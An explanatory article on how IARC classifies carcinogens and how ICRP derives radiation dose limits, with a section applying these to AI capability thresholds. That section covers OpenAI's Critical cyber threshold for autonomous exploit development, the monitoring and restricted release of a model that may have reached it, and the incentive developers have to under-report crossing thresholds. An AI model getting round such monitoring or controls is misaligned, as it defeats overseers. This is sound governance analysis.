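# How IARC Classifies Carcinogens and ICRP Sets Radiation Limits, and What AI Capability Panels Could Borrow

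## Hazards, limits and capability thresholds

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) and the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) are expert bodies that turn scientific evidence about harm into results governments can use. IARC, the cancer research agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), convenes panels of scientists who classify how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer. ICRP, an independent charity, recommends upper limits on the radiation people receive from regulated sources. Both have done this for more than half a century. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now have to make a related judgment about whether a new system is capable enough to be dangerous, for instance at breaking into computer networks, and what should follow if it is. If a panel of outside experts took over part of that judgment, IARC and ICRP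 would be two obvious models for it. The two work very differently, and a few terms are enough to explain most of the difference.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm under some conditions, however unlikely. Risk is the probability of harm at a given level of exposure or use. Drain cleaner is a hazard wherever it is kept, because it burns skin and eyes. The risk is small while the bottle stays sealed on a high shelf, and much larger if someone leaves it open on the floor within a toddler's reach.

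IARC (2019) distinguishes cancer hazards from cancer risks in the Preamble, its published rules for participants, evidence and classification. A cancer hazard is an agent that can cause cancer, and a cancer risk is an estimate of how likely cancer is in people exposed to a particular amount of that agent. Agents include chemicals, viruses and radiation, as well as circumstances of exposure such as working as a painter.

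IARC identifies hazards even where the risk looks low. The Preamble explains that exposure may be low but widespread, so that a small risk affects many people, and that exposure levels in many populations are unknown.

IARC's categories reflect the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not the level of risk. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1, the top category, because there is convincing evidence that each can cause cancer in humans. But risk assessments by other organisations show that the risk after long-term exposure is much higher for smoking (IARC, 2025).

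The category reflects the strength of the evidence that an agent can cause cancer. It does not measure potency, which is how much cancer a given amount of the agent causes. Decades of research on large populations may leave no doubt that a weak carcinogen causes cancer, while a potent one that hardly anyone has studied may have almost no evidence against it. Because these terms are easy to misread, IARC explains in the Preamble that "strong" evidence about an agent's mechanism has nothing to do with potency, and that "probably" and "possibly carcinogenic" have no quantitative significance. "Probably" marks stronger evidence than "possibly", but it does not mean a chance above one half or indicate the share of exposed people who will fall ill.

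### IARC and its four groups

Soon after its foundation in 1965, IARC began to receive frequent requests for lists of known and suspected human carcinogens. An advisory committee recommended in 1970 that experts prepare a compendium, and in 1971 IARC's Governing Council resolved to produce "monographs on the evaluation of carcinogenic risk of chemicals to man", which became the title of the series. The programme soon expanded to cover complex mixtures, occupations, physical agents, infections and medicines, and in 1988 IARC dropped "of chemicals" from the title. "Risk" stayed until 2019, although it was the wrong word by IARC's own definitions. IARC then changed "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" to "identification of carcinogenic hazards" to match what the programme does.

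A separate temporary panel of scientists, called a Working Group, writes each volume of the Monographs and decides its classifications. The panel meets in Lyon for about eight days. It rates three streams of evidence (cancer in humans, cancer in laboratory animals, and the mechanism by which the agent acts on the body), then combines the ratings under the Preamble's rules to place the agent in one of four groups. The 23 July 2026 version of IARC's online database lists 1,060 classified agents.

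| Group | IARC's wording | Agents, July 2026 | A familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | 135 | Tobacco smoking |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic to humans | 98 | Cannabis smoking (announced December 2026, so not in the count) |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic to humans | 329 | Whole-leaf extract of aloe vera |
| 3 | Not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans | 498 | Drinking coffee |

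Group 1 means that the Working Group considers it established that the agent can cause cancer in humans, at least at some level or by some route of exposure.

Group 2A is for agents with substantial evidence against them, but not enough for Group 1. Cannabis smoking is the newest addition. According to Reuters' *Cannabis smoking probably causes cancer, WHO research agency says* (2026), 20 experts from 10 countries found limited evidence linking it to testicular cancer and strong evidence that the smoke can trigger biological changes associated with cancer. They covered joints, pipes and water pipes but not oils, synthetic cannabinoids or vapes that do not burn the plant, so the classification applies only to smoking cannabis.

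The evidence for Group 2B agents is weaker still, and may include nothing useful about people. Aloe vera extract has been in this group since a Working Group evaluated it in 2013. In June 2026 another Working Group added three phthalates, which manufacturers use in cosmetics and to soften the plastic in flooring and cables. IARC (2026) reports that the evidence on cancer in humans was inadequate for all three, so the classification was based on animal studies and mechanistic evidence.

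Group 3 is the largest group and probably the easiest to misunderstand. IARC explains that it often means the agent's potential to cause cancer is unknown and research has significant gaps. Placing an agent there is not a finding that it is safe. Coffee is an odd case because researchers have studied it a great deal. IARC (2022) notes evidence suggesting that drinking coffee does not cause cancer of the pancreas, liver, breast, prostate or womb lining, and studies found less cancer of the liver and womb lining among coffee drinkers. Coffee is still in the same group as substances about which almost nothing is known, because the scheme has no group for agents that do not cause cancer. A Working Group can at most add a sentence describing an agent as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity.

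IARC makes no recommendations on regulation, legislation or other policy in its Monographs because the options vary by place and depend on national priorities. Its Working Groups also do not estimate what would happen at exposures below those in the studies, which is often what a regulator most needs to know. However, IARC holds that identifying a hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health", either directly or through a risk assessment.

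### ICRP and its limits

ICRP is nearly four decades older than IARC. Wilhelm Roentgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and doctors were among the first to see that ionising radiation (radiation with enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms) could harm the people who worked with it. According to ICRP's own history, the second International Congress of Radiology responded to these concerns in 1928 by setting up an International X-ray and Radium Protection Committee. The committee reorganised in 1950 to take better account of radiation outside medicine, and adopted its present name.

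ICRP's *Governance* describes an independent organisation, registered as a charity in England and Wales, with a small secretariat in Ottawa and a community of about 350 experts from around 40 countries, most of them volunteers. ICRP has never been part of a government. Temporary task groups draft its reports under the direction of four standing committees. The Main Commission, which is also the charity's board of trustees, approves every report before publication.

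ICRP is a private body with no power to bind anyone. It mainly issues recommendations and leaves national authorities to write regulations that suit their own countries. Yet legislation in most countries follows the recommendations closely, and the International Atomic Energy Agency bases its safety standards largely on them.

ICRP's current general recommendations, *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007), keep three principles that the Commission introduced thirty years earlier. Justification means that a use of radiation should do more good than harm. Optimisation means keeping doses as low as reasonably possible, given the costs and circumstances. The dose limit is the most radiation that a person in a planned situation should receive from regulated sources in a year.

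ICRP sets its dose limits in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that accounts for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. *Dose limits*, a page of the Commission's online encyclopaedia, ICRPaedia, gives a limit for workers of 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no single year above 50 mSv. The limit for members of the public is 1 mSv a year. Both limits exclude natural background radiation, and exceeding them is against regulations in most countries.

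ICRP's dose limits do not apply to patients, because capping the dose could spoil a diagnosis or weaken a treatment and do more harm than good. They also do not apply in emergencies, where ICRP uses more flexible "reference levels" and informed volunteers on urgent rescue work may accept higher doses than normal. Even where the limits apply, a dose below them is not automatically acceptable. An employer who could cheaply reduce a worker's dose from 15 mSv to 5 should do so under the principle of optimisation, even though 15 is within the limit.

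ICRP derives limits like these through a long calculation from studies of exposed people, but it also has to judge how much risk is acceptable. Together with optimisation, the limits are meant to avoid a risk of cancer and other chance effects "that would be considered intolerable", and no measurement can settle what is intolerable. ICRP openly describes its system as based on both current science and value judgments, which take in ethics, the expectations of society and experience of using the system.

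IARC reports how sure scientists are that something can cause cancer and recommends no policy, while ICRP recommends exposure limits and openly bases them partly on value judgments. Someone who eats bacon twice a week cannot learn from processed meat's Group 1 listing whether to stop, but a hospital radiographer whose badge shows 12 mSv for the year can compare that dose with the limit. To set that limit, though, somebody had to decide what risk a worker may reasonably bear, and IARC's Working Groups never have to defend such a decision.

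IARC's classifications and ICRP's limits both combine science with judgment. An IARC Working Group that finds "sufficient" evidence of cancer in humans has ruled out chance, bias and confounding (the influence of some other factor, such as smoking in a study of miners) with "reasonable confidence", and the group has to judge how much confidence is reasonable. That judgment is about proof, though, and can stay the same whether the agent is a rare solvent or a national food.

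### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or government requires added safeguards or a halt. Several developers have published their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

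OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if, without human intervention, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

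The threshold was already part of the framework, and OpenAI had rated earlier models at High. The company restated the wording on 7 August 2026 because of a forthcoming model called Astra. The night before, it had concluded from early test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended automated monitoring to every use in which the model acted on its own, including training and testing. It released the model less than four weeks later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level, and describes stronger protections against harmful use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had also said that the most advanced cybersecurity functions would go first to a group of testers.

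The distinction between hazard and risk fits this case fairly well. Astra's ability to break into protected systems is a hazard. Restricted access and monitoring are meant to lower the risk without removing the ability, which is how a model can be over the threshold and still be on sale.

The decision also involved two questions that are easy to confuse. The first was whether Astra could do these things, which is a question about evidence, like those a Working Group answers. "Cannot rule out" works much like a grade of evidence, since OpenAI had not established the capability in August but acted anyway. The second was where the threshold should lie, which OpenAI answered in the framework. That is closer to ICRP's work. Someone had to decide that exploits in "many" systems should count as Critical and exploits in two or three should not, and no test could have settled that. The threshold also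 has no figure comparable to ICRP's 20 mSv.

OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged its own model against it. An internal group of its leaders oversees the framework, although OpenAI also said that government agencies and outside safety organisations would test Astra. Other developers work similarly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reworded its threshold for AI research ability in April 2026 after readers said the language could be clearer. The wording matters beyond the companies because such frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

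A developer that must delay or restrict a product when it crosses a capability threshold has a reason to conclude that the product has not crossed it, and outsiders cannot easily check. The argument for a panel of independent experts starts from this problem. The panel could set the threshold, decide whether a product has crossed it, or do both.

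## How an IARC working group reaches a classification

Volume 142, on phthalates, is a good example because it is recent and IARC has posted most of the dates and ratings. It covers butyl benzyl phthalate (BBzP), dibutyl phthalate (DBP) and diisononyl phthalate (DINP), and took more than two years to go from a priority list to a result.

### From nomination to publication

Since 1984 IARC has convened an Advisory Group about every five years to recommend agents for future volumes. Scientists and government agencies nominate agents, and since 2003 the public has been able to as well. IARC (2024) reports that most of the agents the latest group considered came from a public call, and the rest from the 2019 priority list. The group assessed how much evidence there was that people are exposed to each agent and whether existing studies could support a new or updated evaluation, then gave the agent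 high, medium or no priority.

All three phthalates got high priority. According to IARC (2026), there was new animal and mechanistic evidence, and a few studies had suggested a possible link with breast cancer in exposed women. IARC picks the agents for each volume from the priority list, but it can add one out of turn if a new hazard emerges or an old classification urgently needs re-evaluation. The panels therefore mostly review agents that someone already suspects of causing cancer.

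About a year before a meeting, IARC posts the agents it has chosen and asks for data and experts. It published the *Preliminary List of Agents* (2025) for the phthalates in May 2025. It published the *Preliminary List of Participants* (2026) about six weeks before the meeting and asked people outside the panel not to contact or lobby its 23 members. The table compares the Preamble's timetable with IARC's dates for this volume.

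| Step | Planned timing | Phthalates volume |
|---|---|---|
| IARC posts the list of agents | About a year before the meeting | 28 May 2025 |
| Call for Experts closes | About 8 months before | 10 August 2025 |
| Requests to attend as an Observer close | About 4 months before | 10 February 2026 |
| IARC posts participants' names and interests | About 2 months before | 29 April 2026 |
| Call for Data closes | About a month before | 10 May 2026 |
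| Working Group meets in Lyon | About 8 days | 9–16 June 2026 |
| Summary appears | 2 to 4 weeks after | 3 July 2026 |
| Full volume appears | About 9 months after | Due in 2027 |

IARC releases its summaries on time. IARC (2024) released the results on talc 17 days after that meeting closed, and the summaries on the weedkiller atrazine in 2025 and on the phthalates also took 17 days. The full volumes are taking longer than the planned nine months. IARC (2025) expects the atrazine volume in late 2026 or early 2027, a year or more after the meeting. The wait for the volume on cannabis smoking will be 12 to 16 months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Smoking weed is 'probably carcinogenic' to humans, WHO research agency says*.

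A classification can have effects long before then. US-listed shares in four cannabis companies fell by 1% to 7% after the December announcement, when investors had only a journal summary to read.

### What the panel reads

A Working Group generally uses only studies published in the openly available scientific literature or accepted by a journal. It can also use final government reports, public databases and doctoral theses if they give enough detail to judge the methods. IARC says the rule promotes transparency and "protects against citation of premature information".

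The drawback is that some relevant studies never reach a journal. Companies test pesticides and medicines to get them licensed, and the results may stay in a regulator's files. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019), which informed the current rules, acknowledged this problem. For such products, IARC now invites regulators, and companies through the regulators, to make unpublished studies public before the Call for Data closes. The panel can use such a study only if the public material is enough for outsiders to judge how good the study was, what it found, and whether the company reported its results selectively.

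Industry research can count heavily under this rule. The animal evidence against DINP came from studies that Exxon, Monsanto and Aristech Chemical had submitted to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the 1980s and 1990s. The studies found liver tumours in both rats and mice, and the panel could use them because the reports were publicly accessible. A study that a company keeps confidential does not count, even if a regulator has relied on it. This exclusion became important in the dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate.

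IARC's staff search the scientific databases and screen titles and abstracts. Panel members check the screening, read the remaining papers in full, and write draft summaries in the months before the meeting in Lyon. IARC chooses members partly because they have published on the subject, so some will have to evaluate their own work. To limit bias, someone unconnected with a study must write or review its summary, and someone unconnected with it must lead the discussion of it at the meeting.

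The meeting starts with four subgroups revising their drafts on exposure, cancer in humans, cancer in animals, and mechanism. The last three also each propose a rating for their stream of evidence. The exposure subgroup's work helps them judge how well each study measured people's exposure. The whole panel then meets in plenary, where members can challenge drafts they did not work on. The panel adopts the three ratings, and the Meeting Chair proposes an overall classification. No section of the finished volume has an individual author.

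### Rating the three streams

Evidence on cancer in humans is "sufficient" when the panel considers a causal link established. It is "limited" when a causal link is a credible explanation but the panel cannot rule out chance, bias or confounding with reasonable confidence. It is "inadequate" when the studies are too poor, inconsistent or imprecise to support a conclusion, or when there are no studies.

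A fourth rating, "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity", requires several high-quality studies that cover the full range of human exposure and consistently find no association. It applies only to the cancers and conditions studied.

The panel's review of atrazine shows how fine these judgments can be. The results for non-Hodgkin lymphoma as a whole were mixed, and the panel rated them inadequate. But two case–control studies, which compare the past exposures of people with and without a disease, had separated the lymphomas by whether the cancer cells carried a genetic change called t(14;18). In this change, a piece of chromosome 14 has moved to chromosome 18. Atrazine users had much higher odds of lymphoma with the change, but no higher odds of lymphoma without it.

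The panel judged that other pesticides could not account for an association that strong. Patients sometimes remember exposures differently from healthy people, but that was unlikely to explain a difference between lymphoma types, because these patients would not have known which type they had. Chance was harder to rule out, because there were few studies and their results were imprecise. The panel therefore judged the evidence "limited". That seems reasonable, since splitting a disease into subtypes creates more opportunities for a chance finding.

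The same panel also rated the human evidence on alachlor, another weedkiller, as limited. One large, careful study of pesticide applicators in the United States adjusted for smoking, alcohol, asbestos and other pesticides, and found more cancer of the larynx as exposure rose. The panel was satisfied that bias and confounding did not explain this finding, but it could not confidently rule out chance, particularly because nobody had predicted a link with that cancer.

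The animal ratings use the same words but have more mechanical criteria. Evidence is normally sufficient if an agent increases malignant tumours, or a suitable combination of benign and malignant ones, in two species or in two independent studies of one species. One well-conducted study can be enough if it finds the increase in both sexes. A panel may rate the evidence limited if, for example, the agent produced only benign tumours, as DBP did in rats.

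For mechanism the top rating is "strong" instead of "sufficient". It requires consistent results in several experimental systems and a coherent overall picture. Most of this evidence concerns ten "key characteristics of carcinogens", which the toxicologist Martyn Smith and colleagues described in 2016. They are properties that agents already known to cause cancer in humans often share. An agent has one of them if it:

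1. reacts readily with molecules such as DNA, or turns into something that does inside the body;
2. damages genes;
3. interferes with DNA repair or makes the genome unstable;
4. changes how genes switch on and off without altering their sequence;
5. causes oxidative stress, a build-up of reactive molecules that can damage cells;
6. causes chronic inflammation;
7. suppresses the immune system;
8. acts on the body's receptors, for instance those for hormones;
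9. makes cells able to divide indefinitely;
10. alters how cells multiply, die or get nutrients.

A carcinogen need not have all ten key characteristics. Some have one dominant characteristic, which for the gas ethylene oxide is damage to genes. IARC advises caution about oxidative stress unless other characteristics accompany it, because agents that do not cause cancer can also produce it.

When the evidence is strong, the panel also records its source. The best source is people exposed to the agent. Human cells or tissues studied in the laboratory rank second, and "experimental systems", mainly laboratory animals and their cells, rank third. A panel can also find strong evidence that an agent belongs to a class of similar agents that includes a known or probable carcinogen, or that it causes tumours in animals through a mechanism that does not operate in humans.

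### Combining the ratings

The Preamble has a table that converts the three ratings into one of the four groups. In the version below, "strong" means strong evidence of the key characteristics unless the entry says otherwise.

| Cancer in humans | Cancer in animals | Mechanism | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Not necessary | Not necessary | 1 |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in exposed humans | 1 |
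| Limited | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or experimental systems, or limited, or inadequate | 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or tissues | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong, from any source | 2A |
| Limited or inadequate | Not necessary | Strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class with a member in Group 1 or 2A | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | 2B |
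| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in experimental systems, or limited, or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong, from any source | 2B |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | 3 |
| Any other combination | | | 3 |

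DBP had inadequate human evidence, limited animal evidence and strong mechanistic evidence. Only one row of the table has that combination, and it leads to Group 2B regardless of where the mechanistic evidence comes from.

BBzP's classification depended on where its mechanistic evidence came from. Its human evidence was also inadequate, but its animal evidence was sufficient and its mechanistic evidence strong. With those ratings, strong mechanistic evidence from exposed humans would have put it in Group 1, and strong mechanistic evidence from human cells would have put it in Group 2A. The panel chose Group 2B, so the evidence must have come from experimental systems, which IARC confirms for all three phthalates.

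BBzP is in the same group as DBP, despite more evidence against it, because it did not meet the conditions for Group 2A. That group generally requires two of three findings: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, or strong evidence of the key characteristics. At least one of the two must involve people or human cells. BBzP had two findings, but neither met that condition. Even together, tumours in rats and biological changes in laboratory animals leave open whether people would react in the same way.

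Atrazine had the same animal and mechanistic ratings as BBzP, and its mechanistic evidence also came from experimental systems. Its human evidence was rated limited, while BBzP's was rated inadequate, and that difference alone put atrazine in Group 2A. Either the animal or the mechanistic evidence would have been enough for 2A when combined with the human studies. Vinclozolin, a fungicide that the same panel evaluated, had ratings identical to BBzP's and went into 2B. The difference between "probably" and "possibly carcinogenic" for these chemicals therefore depends on two case–control studies, published in 2001 and 2006.

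A panel uses most of its judgment in choosing the ratings. Once it has agreed on those, the table usually determines the group, though in exceptional cases the panel may choose a different one if it explains why.

### Group 3 and the former Group 4

Group 3 does not mean safe. As the last row of the table shows, an agent goes there if its ratings fit no other group. Atrazine and BBzP were both in Group 3 from 1998 until the recent panels moved atrazine to 2A and BBzP to 2B. Atrazine's old listing reflected a lack of evidence, so it was no reason to think atrazine was safe.

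IARC also had a Group 4, for agents "probably not carcinogenic to humans", until it abolished the group in the 2019 revision. The group's only member was caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. The Wadsworth Center staff page *Kurunthachalam Kannan, PhD* describes the phthalates meeting, in which Kannan took part, and still lists Group 4 among the options.

The American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's trade association, complains in *The Revised IARC Monographs Preamble Fails to Meet Current Scientific Benchmarks* that the change means IARC will never conclude that an agent poses no cancer hazard, however much data there is. This is slightly unfair, because a panel can still add a sentence in the agent's favour. But the agent stays in Group 3, and most people who look up the group will not see the sentence, so a company that pays for thorough testing and gets clean results gains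 little from IARC's classification.

### Consensus and confidential drafts

A Working Group tries to reach consensus, which IARC defines as broad agreement but not necessarily unanimity. If it is unclear whether members agree, the Meeting Chair may poll them to see how opinion is divided. The Preamble does not specify a required majority. When members disagree substantially about the science, the volume may summarise the alternative views, the reasons for them and roughly how much support each had. IARC's staff can explain the rules during the evaluation but have no say in the result.

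IARC never releases the drafts. It says they would give "an incomplete and possibly misleading impression" of a consensus that took a week of discussion to develop. This concern has some merit, since an early draft may be the work of one or two people, and the meeting is meant to find what is wrong with it. Members may also find it easier to change their minds if nobody outside will see what they first wrote. If the drafts were public, a company or campaign group could quote a preliminary rating against the final one to suggest that the panel had hidden something.

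The argument against secrecy is that outsiders cannot see how the panel's interpretation of a study changed during its deliberations. If members drop a paper or soften a criticism, nobody else can ask why. The delay in publishing full volumes makes this worse, because outsiders have only a short summary to examine for a year or more.

IARC's explanation justifies keeping drafts secret before publication better than it justifies keeping them secret permanently. Once the final volume is out, readers can compare it with the drafts and are less likely to confuse the two. A stronger argument for never releasing the drafts is that members would write more guardedly if they knew the drafts would become public, but IARC does not make that argument in the Preamble.

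The public-evidence rule makes up for some of the secrecy. Each volume gives or refers to the search terms and the criteria for excluding studies, notes the strengths and weaknesses of individual studies in square brackets, and ends with the reasoning behind the classification. Other scientists cannot see how the panel's opinion developed, but they can read the same studies and repeat the evaluation.

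### The 2019 revision and its critics

The current rules date from January 2019. IARC first invited public comments and held a webinar, and then 21 experts met for three days in November 2018 to agree on recommendations.

The largest change was to the role of mechanistic evidence. Previously, panels reached a preliminary classification from the human and animal evidence and used mechanistic findings only to move it up or down. Panels now rate mechanistic evidence separately, as a third stream. IARC's advisers expected it to provide most of the evidence for some agents, because laboratories were running fewer conventional animal cancer studies and more mechanistic ones. Newer agents also often lacked human studies, because cancer can take many years to appear. The revision also required panels to examine how well each important human study had measured exposure, and it introduced the route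 for unpublished pesticide and drug studies.

DBP is the kind of agent the advisers had in mind. The human studies allowed no conclusion and the rats developed only benign tumours, so IARC placed it in Group 2B on mechanistic evidence alone. It is therefore a good test of the American Chemistry Council's most technical objection, that the key characteristics cannot distinguish carcinogens from other chemicals. The council is not neutral here, since it was funding research by one of the Observers at the phthalates meeting.

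Smith and colleagues compiled the list of characteristics by looking at known carcinogens. This shows that carcinogens tend to have these characteristics, but not how many harmless chemicals have them too. IARC acknowledges this limitation for oxidative stress. DBP had four characteristics besides oxidative stress, and IARC regards a combination as stronger evidence, but a combination is convincing only if it is rare among harmless chemicals.

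The council would prefer panels to start with a specific hypothesis about the steps by which an agent causes cancer, and then test it. IARC replies, in words taken from the US National Academies, that the key characteristics avoid "a narrow focus on specific pathways and hypotheses". A panel that tests one hypothesis can miss a carcinogen that works in some other way, while a panel that looks for general warning signs will raise more false alarms.

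The council also wanted outside scientists to review each volume, and the public to comment on it, before IARC finalises it. IARC made neither change. Its advisers considered the internal checks more rigorous than a journal's, because several colleagues, then the subgroup, then the whole panel review each draft. But all these reviewers belong to the panel that will issue the result. Outside review would be more independent, but it would lengthen a process that already runs late, and public comment would give companies a formal opportunity to press for changes.

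Another complaint was that the Preamble gives no guidance for evaluating study quality reproducibly. This is partly wrong, since the Preamble has long lists of things to consider, such as whether researchers assigned animals to groups at random. But it doesn't assign them weights, so two panels could judge the same study differently.

That may have happened with BBzP. The two rat studies behind its "sufficient" rating in 2026 date from 1982 and 1997, so both existed when the earlier panel put it in Group 3. This would probably not trouble IARC's advisers, who considered expert judgment essential and warned against fixing the methods too rigidly in the Preamble because the science keeps changing.

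## How ICRP turns risk estimates into dose limits

An IARC Working Group meets for about eight days, whereas ICRP discussed its current general recommendations for eight years before adopting them in March 2007. ICRP has more to settle, because it has to estimate how much harm a dose of radiation causes, decide how much of that harm people should have to bear, and persuade enough governments to put the answer into law.

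### From task group to national law

Temporary task groups have drafted most ICRP reports since 1962, and ICRP's *Task Groups* lists subjects as different as uranium mines, prostate implants and space travel. Four standing committees, on effects, doses, medicine and application, check the drafts before the Main Commission approves them.

Lindell, Dunster and Valentin (1999), in *International Commission on Radiological Protection*, explain that most members of a task group usually come from outside ICRP's own structure. The general recommendations, which contain the dose limits, are an exception. All nine people who drafted the 1990 edition were current or emeritus members of the Main Commission or its secretary, so the Commission largely wrote the text it approved. Because Lindell and Dunster were among the nine, their account of ICRP's reasoning is well informed but hardly neutral.

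Outsiders can comment on ICRP's drafts through public consultation. ICRP held its first consultation in the late 1980s, on the draft of the 1990 Recommendations. Consultations became regular once the internet made them practical, and ICRP now requires them for all its reports except those that are mostly tables of computed values. It held two rounds for the 2007 Recommendations. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, also ran seven workshops on those recommendations and assessed four successive drafts in detail.

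IARC, by contrast, never releases its drafts. The difference makes some sense, because public comment cannot change whether a chemical causes cancer, while people who will work under a dose limit have a fair claim to be heard on how much risk they should run. But consultation also lets the nuclear industry argue for cheaper rules, and IARC wants to avoid lobbying of this kind.

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) does much of the scientific review. The UN General Assembly set it up in 1955 to assess the evidence on radiation exposure and its effects. UNSCEAR estimates risks but does not recommend limits. ICRP draws on its reviews, adds its own judgments and makes recommendations. For example, the method for estimating inherited harm in ICRP's 2007 Recommendations comes from a 2001 UNSCEAR report, and the two bodies' estimates are essentially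 the same. The division of labour is not strict, because ICRP also has its own committee on radiation effects.

ICRP's recommendations then pass into international standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency's governing body has decided that the agency's safety standards must take them into account. The 1982 standards were based on the 1977 Recommendations, and the 1996 standards on the 1990 Recommendations. European directives also use ICRP's recommendations, and ICRP notes that an International Labour Organisation convention on radiation protection refers to them specifically.

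National authorities decide whether and how to adopt ICRP's recommendations. In Britain, the Health Protection Agency's *Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK* (2009) advised the government on them. The United States kept its older limit for workers of 50 mSv a year after ICRP lowered its own in 1990.

### Absorbed, equivalent and effective dose

ICRP expresses its main limits as effective doses. The calculation starts with the absorbed dose, the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue. Its unit is the gray (Gy), equal to one joule per kilogram.

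Some kinds of radiation do more damage than others for the same absorbed energy. ICRP therefore multiplies the absorbed dose by a radiation weighting factor, which is 1 for X-rays and 20 for alpha particles, the heavy particles that radium and plutonium give off. The result is the equivalent dose, in sieverts (Sv).

Organs also differ in how readily radiation causes cancer in them. To allow for this, ICRP multiplies the equivalent dose to each organ by a tissue weighting factor and adds up the results:

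effective dose = sum over all organs of (tissue weighting factor × equivalent dose)

The tissue weighting factors add up to 1, so if every tissue in the body receives 10 mSv, the effective dose is 10 mSv. Now suppose that only a worker's lungs are exposed and that they absorb 10 milligrays. If the source is X-rays, the equivalent dose to the lungs is 10 mSv. The tissue weighting factor for the lungs is 0.12, so the effective dose is 1.2 mSv. If the source is an inhaled alpha emitter, the equivalent dose is 200 mSv and the effective dose is 24 mSv, which is more than the yearly average allowed for workers.

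Nobody can measure effective dose directly inside a living body. A radiographer's badge records a related quantity at the surface, and the employer estimates the effective dose from that.

ICRP averages the tissue weighting factors over both sexes and all ages, although some risks, such as that of breast cancer, are very different for men and women. It argues that separate limits by age and sex "could prove unnecessarily discriminatory", and that the system protects both sexes well enough without them. The quantity ICRP uses for its limits therefore already includes a judgment about fairness.

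### Detriment and the risk coefficients

Radiation harms people in two ways. High doses kill enough cells to damage tissue, causing injuries such as burns or cataracts. This happens only above a threshold, so a low enough limit can prevent it. Radiation can also cause cancer and inherited disorders. Whether they occur is a matter of chance, and a higher dose makes them more likely. ICRP uses the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which assumes that this probability rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. Some scientists dispute this model.

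ICRP combines all the harm that occurs by chance into one measure, called detriment. To do this, it has to decide how a cured skin cancer compares with a fatal leukaemia. Lindell and colleagues describe detriment as the probability of causing total harm equivalent to one death that takes away an average of 15 years of life.

ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991) gave fatal cancers and severe inherited disorders a weight of 1. ICRP weighted each non-fatal cancer by how often that type of cancer kills, from about 0.01 for skin cancer to 0.99 for leukaemia. It then adjusted for the years of life lost. In 2007 it based the calculation on the number of cancers instead of deaths, and weighted them for lethality and for the effect on quality of life.

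ICRP's estimates of cancer risk come mainly from studies of people exposed to radiation, especially the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. ICRP estimates the risk for each organ and reduces it, by half for most cancers, because low or slowly received doses seem to do less harm per unit of dose than the sudden doses from the bombs. It then weights each cancer by severity and averages the results across sexes, ages and populations.

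For inherited disorders there is no clear evidence in humans, so ICRP relies on mouse experiments combined with data on natural human mutation rates.

The results are nominal risk coefficients, which give the detriment per sievert. "Nominal" means that they apply to an imaginary average population.

| Population | Year | Cancer | Inherited disorders | Total detriment per sievert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
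| Whole population | 1990 | 6.0% | 1.3% | 7.3% |
| Whole population | 2007 | 5.5% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Adult workers | 1990 | 4.8% | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Adult workers | 2007 | 4.1% | 0.1% | 4.2% |

The workers' figures are lower partly because the whole population includes children, who are more sensitive to radiation. The figures for inherited disorders fell by a factor of six to eight between 1990 and 2007. One reason is that ICRP now counts effects in only the first two generations, because it no longer trusted the assumptions behind its earlier calculation, which covered all future generations.

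### What the limits mean as risks

Multiplying the limits by the 2007 coefficients gives the detriment for someone who receives exactly the maximum dose.

| Exposure | Calculation | Detriment | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, 20 mSv in one year | 0.02 Sv × 4.2% | 0.084% | 1 in 1,200 |
| Worker, 20 mSv every year from 18 to 64 | 0.94 Sv × 4.2% | 3.9% | 1 in 25 |
| Member of the public, 1 mSv in one year | 0.001 Sv × 5.7% | 0.0057% | 1 in 17,500 |
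| Member of the public, 1 mSv every year for 80 years | 0.08 Sv × 5.7% | 0.46% | 1 in 220 |

The 1 in 1,200 risk covers the rest of the worker's life, not just the year of the dose, because a cancer caused by that dose would probably appear decades later. It also includes non-fatal cancers and inherited disorders at their assigned weights, so it is not purely a chance of death.

The coefficients do not give a particular person's risk. A 20-year-old woman and a 60-year-old man who receive the same effective dose have different risks, and ICRP says that estimating the effect on an individual requires data specific to that person. The radiographer whose badge shows 12 mSv can calculate a risk of about 1 in 2,000, but this is the risk for an average worker with that dose.

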